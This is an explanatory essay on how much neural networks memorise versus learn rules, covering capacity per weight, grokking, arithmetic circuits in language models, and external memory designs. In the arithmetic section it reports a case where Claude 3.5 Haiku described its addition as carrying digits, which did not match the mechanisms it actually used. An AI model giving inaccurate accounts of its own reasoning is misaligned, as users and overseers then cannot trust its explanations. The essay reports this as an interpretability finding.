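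The amount a model must memorise falls as it sees more examples, at a rate that depends on the task. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, measured what a model retains about its training examples beyond what it has learned about their source. For categories that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, a learner with n examples of a category must retain on the order of d/n bits. Averaging the examples cancels some of the noise, so the learner can keep fewer coordinates of the average and still recognise the category. For the yes-or-no features, the requirement falls much faster, as d/4ⁿ. If d is 10,000, then ignoring constant factors, ten examples reduce the requirement to 1,000 bits in the first task, and five reduce it to about ten bits in the second.

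Feldman and colleagues connect this to language models, which must predict the next token in many contexts that resemble only a few passages in their training data. The connection is loose because the proofs concern simple categories that are independent of one another. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* concludes that it is unclear how far the earlier results extend to typical datasets.

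Unlike an irrelevant feature, a birth date must be stored no matter how much data a model sees. A model that has read the date a thousand times still needs the same 13 bits to store it. The facts claim rests on information of this kind, so it matters how much of it a network can hold.

### How many bits a weight can hold

To measure how much a language model remembers, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Because the values were random, they could calculate exactly how much information the facts contained, about 47 bits per person, excluding the name. They wrote the facts into short biographies, trained language models on the biographies and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to predict the facts as well as it did.

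Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per weight, whatever their size or shape. With 100 exposures, they stored about one. Rounding each weight to eight bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to four bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens. Such strings contain no pattern, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised this only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The networks they list for this measurement have at most seven million weights, so applying the figure to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

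Morris and colleagues count everything that helps a model reproduce exact strings, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, which most of their models were trained on in many different wordings and could later use to answer questions. Linking a fact to a name in a usable form probably takes up some of the capacity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small networks that learned random labels stored even less, about 0.78 bits per weight.

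Suppose a system needs a billion facts of 40 bits each, or 40 billion bits in total.

| Measurement | Bits per weight | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 11 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 20 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 40 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 51 billion |

At one byte per weight, the 20-billion-weight network takes up 20 gigabytes, four times the space an ideal file would need to hold the same facts. A network is therefore an inefficient way to store facts, but not an unreasonable one.

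Real training is less efficient. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was useless, a model's capacity to store facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages, much as a web address at the top of a page might, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

The number of facts to store is also unclear. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion weights could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites another group's estimate that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion weights. The largest model in Li's study has 1.6 trillion weights. At two bits per weight, it could hold 80 billion facts of 40 bits each. Either such models store facts far less efficiently than the experiments suggest, or they store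 an enormous number of them, or they use most of their weights for something else.

None of these measurements tests the incompressibility claim, because the experimenters chose data that can't be compressed. Real facts are partly predictable from one another. Even the invented biographies contain an example, since a person's employer determines the city where they work.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

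Most subjects mix rules with facts. English speakers form the past tense of "jump" by rule but have to remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses how one network can both learn rules and memorize facts.

In this model, each input is a list of d random numbers. A hidden rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and labels the input by whether the total is positive or negative. A fraction ε of the training examples get their labels from a coin flip instead, and the learner doesn't know which ones. It has to apply the rule correctly to new inputs and also reproduce the random labels it has seen.

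Writing down the rule takes d numbers, however many examples follow it, but each exception takes another bit. The simplest network also has d weights and can fit at most about 2d random labels. It can't learn the rule and memorize the exceptions at the same time. If its weights match the rule, it gets half the exceptions wrong, and changing them to fit the exceptions makes it less accurate on the examples that follow the rule.

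Much wider networks can do both. Farné and colleagues studied networks whose early layers stay fixed and random while only the last layer learns. The output of such a network has a part that varies in proportion to the inputs, with strength μ₁, and a more irregular part, with strength μ⋆. The proportional part can represent the rule, and the irregular part can correct individual answers. For one standard training method, they derived the best balance:

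μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If a tenth of the examples are exceptions, the two parts should be about equally strong. If half are, the irregular part should be more than twice as strong as the other. At this balance, the network recalls every exception and learns the rule as well as the method allows. If the irregular part is too weak, the network can learn the rule that well only by forgetting some exceptions. Making it too strong still lets the network recall them all, but it learns the rule less well.

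Exceptions also slow learning. With this method, 100 times as much data reduces the error on the rule only tenfold, while an ideal learner that didn't have to recall the exceptions would reduce it a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can learn at the faster rate and still remember the exceptions.

They then tried a version with photographs, in which networks had to tell cats from dogs and also remember random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. With fixed random features, the setting with the best accuracy on cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. A four-layer network that learned its own features reached its best accuracy on cats and dogs while remembering every car label. The experiment doesn't show how training achieved this, or whether the extra layers were responsible.

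Both the theory and the photographs suggest that a compact rule and a long list of exceptions can share one set of weights. A network's total size is therefore a poor guide to the complexity of the rules it has learned.

### Does recall still depend on size?

If facts can't be compressed but skills can, newer models should need fewer weights for reasoning but just as many for facts. Li tested this with 1,400 questions about such things as the founding years of obscure institutions and the work of little-known researchers. Across 93 public models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which explained 91 per cent of the variation. Facts need storage but not much computation per answer. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number in use. Similarly, Allen-Zhu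 and Li found that a model of this type stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary one, though it used under 9 per cent of its weights at a time.

Li also compared models of different ages. Earlier researchers had found that the number of weights needed for a given level of ability on standard benchmarks halves about every three and a half months. If the number needed to store facts fell as quickly, scores on Li's test should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of a fixed size. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero.

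Some of the relation to size may come from the choice of questions, because Li discarded those that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. But Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar relation by asking 38 models to list academic references on 24 topics and checking whether the references existed. For 16 models with between one billion and 405 billion weights, size and the number of papers on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality. In three of the four model families, a tenfold increase in size raised the quality score by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from zero to one. Ten times as many papers on a topic raised it by only about 0.08.

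The evidence that reasoning improves without extra size is weaker. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that knowledge scores rise more consistently with size than reasoning scores do, but larger models also differ in design and training data. Even addition depends on size. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a family of models that write out their reasoning and found that accuracy falls exponentially as the sums get longer. Doubling the number of weights let a model handle sums about 1.6 times as long. The procedure for addition fits in a few lines, so the larger models can't have needed the extra weights to store it, but they may make fewer mistakes per step.

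Tests of factual recall, too, measure retrieval as well as storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model has not stored from those it has stored but fails to produce. By that measure, frontier models such as GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when answering directly, but only 11 or 12 per cent when they reasoned first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning lets models produce facts they otherwise miss, even after many attempts. Better reasoning can therefore raise a factual score without any new storage. Size still affects how much a model stores. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 per cent at one billion weights to 23 per cent at 27 billion.

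### Which tasks depend on rare facts?

For some tasks, a sceptic could rightly object that founding years and obscure references are trivia and have little to do with intelligence. Playing chess, proving a theorem from stated axioms and summarising a supplied document all need few rare facts. A model could fail every question on Li's test and still be excellent at mathematics.

Many other tasks depend on facts that are individually rare but come up often as a group. Repairing an old program may require knowing how one version of one library handles an empty file. A legal question may depend on a single obscure judgment, and a diagnosis on a side effect that few doctors have seen. Li's questions are trivial, but they probably test the same kind of memory.

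Small gaps in that memory also add up. If a task depends on 20 facts and a system knows each with 95 per cent probability, it will know all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, this rises to 82 per cent. The calculation assumes that the gaps are independent and that the system can't look anything up. With an external memory, a system could look up the rare facts a task depends on, so they wouldn't need to be in its weights.

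A system can also reason from the facts it remembers. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle cases it has never seen. A chemist who remembers one unusual reaction, for example, can use it as a step in making a compound that no textbook describes. General chemistry helps the chemist work out where the step belongs, but someone first had to observe that the reaction happens.

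## Do neural networks learn rules or tables?

A network that adds correctly might have learned a procedure for addition or stored the answers from its training examples. Both give the same results on those examples, so researchers have to test the network on new problems or examine its internal computations to tell which it did.

A neural network that does well on new examples can also store arbitrary answers. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by giving a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network with 1.65 million weights learned every label, but it got only 9.8 per cent of new images right, which is no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the network again fitted every training image and got 86 per cent of new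 images right. Another network learned 95 per cent of about a million random labels on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories. These results refuted one traditional explanation of why networks do well on new examples, which was that they are effectively too simple to store arbitrary answers.

The random CIFAR-10 labels come to only about a tenth of a bit per weight, well within the capacities reported in the last section. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a learner that can fit any labelling does not choose from a simple set of functions, so such simplicity can't explain its success on new data. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting noise, can't explain it either, because Zhang and colleagues' network lost only about three percentage points of accuracy without it.

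These experiments establish that networks can memorise, but not that they do so when the labels follow a pattern. The distinction between memorising and generalising is also less sharp than it seems. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) built networks entirely out of lookup tables. A single table of whole images has no entry for a new image, so Chatterjee limited each table to a few inputs and arranged the tables in layers. A table with eight yes-or-no inputs has only 256 entries, so 50,000 training images average about 200 per entry, and nearly every new image matches an entry that is already filled in. On several tasks made from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, these networks did significantly better than chance on new images, and adding layers improved them. They could also memorise random data, although with more difficulty than real data. A system made only of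 tables can therefore answer new questions if the tables are small and many examples share each entry.

### A network that learned to add on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, they run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. A complete table of these sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries and takes up about 11 kilobytes. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30 per cent of the sums and tested it on the rest.

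After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised its 3,830 training sums and answered them all correctly, but it did badly on sums it had not seen. For thousands more passes, nothing seemed to change. Then, at around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats each number as a rotation. At one of the frequencies it uses, the number a corresponds to 14a/113 turns of a circle. For 100 that is 12.39 turns, which ends 0.39 of a turn from the start, and 50 ends at 0.19. Adding the two rotations gives 0.58, which is also where 37 ends. Whole turns don't change where a rotation ends, so the network never has to subtract 113.

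The network represents each rotation by its cosine and sine, and combines two rotations using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb),

where w = 2πk/113 and k is the frequency. It then gives every possible answer c a score that is roughly

Σ cos(w(a + b − c)),

added up over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would work in principle, but some wrong answers would score 0.998, and the slightest error could put them ahead. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer to 100 + 50 scores 5. Its neighbour 38 scores −2, and the best wrong answers, 21 and 53, score only 2.6.

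Several checks support this account. The network's middle layer has 512 neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a cut-off. Of these, 433 closely follow a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its loss. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

Training does not always find the same version of the rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that small transformers use between three and eight frequencies, while a simpler type of network uses about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 56 here. Changing the training settings can also produce a different mechanism.

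The network is much larger than the rule it carries out. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 227,000 weights. At four bytes each, they take up about 900 kilobytes, about 80 times as much as the complete table. An ordinary program would need only a few instructions to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

### Why training gives up a table that works

It may seem odd that training replaces a table that already gets every training example right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights. With weight decay, training minimises

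loss on the training examples + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when all the answers are right, a network can reduce the first term by making them more confident, but this takes larger weights. Training therefore favours whichever mechanism gives confident answers with smaller weights, and Varma and colleagues call such a mechanism more efficient. Every new example makes a table less efficient, because the network has one more answer to store. The rule already covers the new example, so its cost stays the same. Above some critical number of examples, the rule becomes cheaper. The table comes first only because the network learns it faster.

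To test this, they trained some networks on random labels, which forced them to memorise, and others on enough data that nearly all of the output came from the rule. As the number of examples grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence, while the networks that used the rule did not.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they made no errors, then continued training them on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the omitted sums fell to almost zero, although nothing in the new training data contradicted the rule. As the theory predicts, the strength of the weight decay did not affect how small the subset had to be. The researchers estimated the critical size at somewhat below 1,500 sums, or about an eighth of the table.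 Of 200 new networks trained on subsets slightly above that size, at least six learned a mixture of table and rule, and one of these got 83 per cent of the unseen sums right.

Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it takes longer, so weight decay can't be the full explanation. Varma and colleagues suspect that the training method itself has some similar bias. Favoring small weights is also different from favoring short programs. The two happen to favor the same solution on modular addition, but weight decay leaves the number of weights unchanged and doesn't penalize the number of bits needed to describe them.

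*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a different account of the change, in which weight decay turns a distorted version of the wave-based rule into a clean one by pruning the frequencies the rule doesn't need. If that is right, the early network is closer to a noisy rule than to a table. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes restricting the network so that it can't form a table. The restrictions either limit the geometry of the network's internal numbers or force it to treat a + b and b + a alike, in the expectation that training will then skip the memorising stage. To choose such restrictions, designers must know in advance what kind of rule the network should find.

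### How language models add

A general language model learns arithmetic from problems scattered through ordinary text, and solves them with the same weights it uses for everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four such models, with 6 billion to 70 billion weights, answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one part of the model at a time with that part's activity on a different problem, and measured how much the output changed. In Meta's Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance on each arithmetic operation.

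Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of those 3,200 neurons to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others when the first number is even. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, and the small increases add up to make 158 the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit its pattern fell from 95 per cent to about 66 per cent on average. Accuracy fell no further partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer.

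These heuristics are not a table, since there are about half a million additions with a result of 1,000 or less. They are not a reliable procedure either. When the model got a problem wrong, it still had relevant heuristics, but together they raised the right answer's score by less than usual. The heuristics also developed without anything like grokking. In copies of Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, saved throughout its training, heuristics were already the main mechanism in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and they gradually approached their final form.

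Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the clock-face rule. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and a newer version of Llama. All three models represent a number roughly as a helix, using nine values. One value rises in proportion to the number, and the other eight form four pairs that move around circles as the number increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

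Adding 36 and 59 shows how this helps. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. They add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the position shared by every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, the position of 95. In GPT-J, the middle layers bring the two numbers together, the next few build the helix for their sum, and the last ones turn that helix into an answer.

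To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and inserted the nine fitted values for a number from a different sum. This shifted the output towards the other sum's answer 86 per cent as much as inserting the model's full internal state did. Inserting nine values chosen by a standard statistical method shifted it 74 per cent as much. The helix did worse than that method on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't fully describe how these models represent numbers.

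Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to get a result near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its response described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which matches neither path.

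The last-digit path relies on a small table, since there are only 100 pairs of digits, but the model uses it in many contexts. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in a list of astronomical observations, where one begins at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It is active in journal citations, where a volume number ending in 6 and a journal founded just after a year ending in 9 imply a publication year ending in 5. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Like Chatterjee's networks, this part of the model is a table that works as a general rule because the model applies it to many different inputs.

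### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

The studies' findings are mostly compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe how the models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that use those representations. A neuron that is active for even numbers follows the circle with period 2, and one that is active for results between 150 and 180 gives an estimate of size. A neuron that responds to one circle of the helix would look like a heuristic in isolation.

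They disagree about the step that turns two numbers into their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use trigonometric identities, as the small network for modular addition does, but they could not isolate that calculation. They accept that the clock method may be one of several that the models combine, and it seems to matter less in the newer Llama model. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100 right, and Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 per cent. These scores could result from many approximate rules or from one exact rule that the model carries out noisily.

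The four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied treat a number such as 226 as a single token, so they receive no separate digits for the school method to work on. The researchers warn that models that split numbers into digits may work differently. These studies also concern answers that a model gives in one step, whereas a model that writes out its working can follow the school method one digit at a time.

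### A very small network that extrapolates

If networks memorize tables because they have enough capacity to do so, smaller networks might have to learn rules instead. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) tested this by training four transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest, with about 1,460 weights, solved all four omitted problems in each of ten attempts. The three larger networks, which ranged from 5,260 weights to 10.6 million, solved every problem they had trained on but failed the omitted ones every time. When trained on a list of 50 capital cities, the smallest network recalled 8 per cent of them, while the others recalled all of them. No network solved the omitted arithmetic problems after training on both tasks together.

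This is weak evidence for a general trade-off. The forty successes come from repeated attempts at only four problems. Barron and White tested each network every 250 steps and reported its best result, and the omitted problems counted towards that result. The smallest network also had not learned to add. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and under 5 per cent of the subtractions.

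The smallest network may have behaved differently for some reason other than lack of capacity. The answers to the 196 training problems contain about 830 bits, and its 1,460 weights could hold about 1,100 bits even at 0.78 bits per weight, the lowest capacity reported in the last section. Nanda and colleagues' network was about 150 times as large and still learned a rule that covers every possible input, but it had 3,830 training examples and much stronger weight decay. According to Varma and colleagues' theory, training on only 196 examples favours a table whatever the network's size.

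### Separating recall from reasoning

Large networks usually learn rules and store exceptions in the same weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) partly separated the two in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method estimates how sharply the loss rises, on average across examples, when the weights move slightly in a given direction. A direction that many examples rely on has a relatively large average effect because it moderately affects most of them. One that serves a single memorised passage may have an enormous effect on that passage, but its average effect is small because it hardly affects anything else. They removed the directions with the smallest average effect and looked at which abilities survived.

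They first tried this edit on an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. Before the edit, the classifier gave 82 per cent of those images their random label and about 10 per cent their true one. Afterwards, it gave 3.5 per cent their random label and 66.5 per cent their true one, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67 to 72 per cent. So the classifier already contained enough general structure to recognise most of the mislabelled images, but the random labels it had memorised were overriding that structure.

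Merullo and colleagues then edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text but barely affected its reasoning. Arithmetic declined even more than factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly arrived at 20 + 80 + 160, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of harder mathematics questions fell by a third, while its score on computer science questions from the same test did not change.

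Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may depend on directions in the weights that few other tasks use. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it ranks directions by how much the model relies on them across all its data. A perfect algorithm for addition would look like memorised material if sums were rare enough in the text. Recall of facts follows the same pattern. Recall of countries' largest cities, which come up often, barely changed, while recall of company chief executives fell by 78 per cent. The table therefore shows which abilities use widely shared structure, but a poor score doesn't prove that an ability depends on stored answers.

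### Inputs longer than any in training

Long inputs are a good test of whether a network has learned a procedure, because the school method works for both small numbers and numbers with fifty digits, while heuristics for numbers up to 1,000 do not apply to the longer ones. Standard networks often fail this test. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, report that a transformer that perfectly reverses strings of 40 symbols does no better than chance on strings of 50.

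He and Wu trace the failure to the information a network uses at each step. Suppose it stores every symbol under its position in the string. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, it has never used the label "position 41", so anything it does there is consistent with its training examples. Their alternative uses a counter that goes up by one for each input symbol and down by one for each output symbol. At each step on the way down, the network outputs the symbol that came in when the counter last had the same value. The part that learns receives only the result of the search for a match, not the counter's value. It has to handle just eight situations, all of which occur in strings of two symbols, so longer strings present nothing new.

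He and Wu built this kind of memory into a machine and trained only the small controller that operates it. The controller was trained on strings of at most five symbols, but after they enlarged the counters, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. Another version, trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, solved five standard tasks, including binary addition, that ordinary networks fail on longer strings.

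The learned rule in this design is tiny, and working memory holds everything that grows with the input. But He and Wu supplied the counters and the matching, which make up much of the solution, and their tasks are artificial. Their results prove that a few short examples can be enough to learn a rule that works on enormously long inputs, but not that ordinary training would discover a suitable memory by itself. The reasoning models in the last section could write out their working and still made more mistakes as sums got longer.

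### When a compact rule wins

A rule has the advantage over a table when a task has many different inputs and training covers enough of them. Single-digit addition has only 100 cases, so a table may always be more efficient.

Whether a network learns a rule also depends on how much partial solutions help. In modular addition, knowing roughly how large the answer is doesn't help the network's main mechanism, and a half-built rule gives little benefit. Varma and colleagues say that the sudden switch from table to rule depends on there being no intermediate solutions. In language, many partial solutions are useful. A neuron that detects when an answer is an even number makes text slightly easier to predict, so training can reinforce it long before any complete procedure exists. Once many such neurons together get most sums right, replacing them with an exact rule would improve predictions little.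 This probably explains why the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B grew steadily and no exact rule displaced them.

A network also has to be able to run the rule. A model that receives 226 as a single token and must answer in one pass is less able to use the school method than one that receives separate digits and can write down its carries. Finzi and colleagues' networks for rule 54 learned the short rule only when they could work through intermediate steps and were trained with enough compute.

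This evidence shows which algorithms training finds, but the incompressibility claim is about which algorithms exist. Llama3-8B uses thousands of neurons to add numbers up to 1,000, but an ordinary electronic circuit can do it with about 50 logic gates, faster and without errors. The model's large collection of heuristics is therefore no evidence that addition needs one. Nobody has a short rule for judging whether an essay is persuasive or a plan is sensible, so we can't tell by the same comparison whether the heuristics that models use for such tasks are as wasteful as those for addition or already close to the shortest method that works as fast.

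## Can knowledge be stored outside the part that reasons?

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed building a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that gives up most encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for ability. It would look up facts when it needed them. If this works, the part that reasons could be small, but the system as a whole would still need a large store of facts.

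Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* makes the practical case for a small reasoning core that looks facts up. A large model asked which email in an inbox matters most still multiplies through weights that store the order of the kings of England. When a question does require that fact, a short summary from a search engine would supply it with several orders of magnitude less computation. Goedecke also estimates that a phone would take about thirty seconds per token to run a large model, because the weights don't fit in its fast memory. A core with a few billion weights could fit.

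Karpathy blames the size of present models on their training. A model has to predict the next token of arbitrary web pages without looking anything up, so it stores a lot of material that is no use for reasoning. The training text also mixes examples of good thinking with facts. Karpathy expects models to grow before they shrink, because large models will be needed to rewrite the training data in a cleaner form.

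Two results from earlier sections fit the proposal. Merullo and colleagues removed most of a model's memorised passages with an edit that left its logical reasoning almost intact. Li found that newer models recalled no more rare facts than older models of the same size, even though their reasoning scores were higher.

### Looking facts up as text

Retrieval-augmented generation is the most common way to supply a model with facts from outside. A small separate network converts every passage in a collection into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The system converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and pastes those passages into the prompt. The model receives the facts through its working memory and spends computation reading them.

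Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, measured how retrieval affects small models. Retrieving passages from the English Wikipedia raised the average score of a model with 1.4 billion weights on seven tests of specific knowledge from 46.9 to 49.2 per cent, using 1.7 times the computation. With passages from 70 terabytes of raw web text, the score was 46.1 per cent, lower than without retrieval. A larger collection didn't help when the retriever returned poor passages from it. The retriever was simple, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a better system would probably gain more.

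### Storing facts in weights that are rarely used

A memory layer stores learned numbers instead of text, arranged as a large set of key-value pairs. The network computes a query from its current internal numbers, finds the keys that best match the query and adds their values to its calculation. Training adjusts the keys and values along with the network's other weights, so nobody decides what each pair stores.

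Comparing a query with a million keys for every token would be slow. In 2019 Guillaume Lample's team avoided this by building each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys give a million combinations, but the network needs only 2,000 comparisons to find the best ones. Pouransari and colleagues note that later models with this kind of layer did better on factual tests.

The researchers' own design, developed at Apple, chooses memories by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by subject, then kept splitting each group into 16 until they had four levels, with 65,536 groups at the bottom. In the main experiments, every group in the top three levels has its own block of weights. Given a question, the system works down these three levels, choosing the closest group at each, and attaches those groups' blocks to a small main network called the anchor. During training,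 each document changes only the anchor and the three blocks for its groups. A third-level block is active for about one document in 4,096, so unrelated documents don't overwrite what it stores.

| Model | Weights in use | Weights stored | Specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million, ordinary | 160 million | 160 million | 34.1% |
| 160 million, with memories | 178 million | 4.8 billion | 40.3% |
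| 410 million, ordinary | 410 million | 410 million | 40.9% |
| 410 million, with memories | 460 million | 13.1 billion | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion, ordinary | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion | 49.7% |
| 1.4 billion, with memories | 1.6 billion | 22.5 billion | 54.9% |

Between 94 and 97 per cent of the stored weights are in the memory bank. The models with memories also trained on twice as much text, which accounts for part of the gain. With one fixed block of the same size attached for every question, the models scored 35.7, 41.8 and 51.3 per cent, so choosing blocks by topic added about four points.

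The effect on rare facts was much greater. The largest model's accuracy at giving atomic numbers rose from 17 to 83 per cent for the chemical elements that the training text mentions least often. On tests of common knowledge and reading comprehension, choosing blocks by topic added less than one point at every size. Pouransari and colleagues left improvements in reasoning to future work.

They did find a weak sign that moving rare facts out of the anchor frees it for other things. With the fixed block attached, the 410-million-weight anchor scored 2.3 points higher on the common-knowledge tests than an ordinary model with the same amount of training, but the block gave it 12 per cent more weights.

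### A lookup table that improved reasoning

Sloan points out that the largest possible language model would be a table listing the next token for every possible text. With 65,000 different tokens and texts of 200,000 tokens, it would have about 10^962,000 entries. Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, instead uses a table in which each lookup depends only on the last two or three tokens.

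Even this table would be too large if every phrase had its own row. After merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple", the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, which form ten billion possible pairs and 10¹⁵ possible triples. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses hashing, a fixed calculation that assigns each phrase to one of a limited number of rows. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, so Engram looks up each phrase in eight tables that use different calculations. Two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others.

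Each row holds learned numbers, which are the same wherever the phrase occurs. A gate then decides how much of them to use:

α = σ(h · k/√d).

Here h represents the text so far, k comes from the retrieved rows, d is the length of both h and k, and σ maps the result to between zero and one. If the retrieved numbers don't fit the context, α is close to zero and they have little effect on the network.

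Cheng and colleagues compared two models trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Each had 26.7 billion weights and used 3.8 billion of them per token. The ordinary model had 72 "experts", which are blocks of weights, and selected six of them for each token. The Engram model had 55 experts and kept 5.7 billion weights, or 21 per cent of the total, in its tables. A third model had the same 55 experts and larger tables, which held 18.5 billion weights.

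| Test | Ordinary | Engram, same total size | Engram, larger tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| Facts about less-known subjects (PopQA) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |

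At equal size, the tables helped reasoning more than recall. The small gains on the last two tests are consistent with Li's finding that recall depends on a model's total number of weights, since Engram moved weights without adding any.

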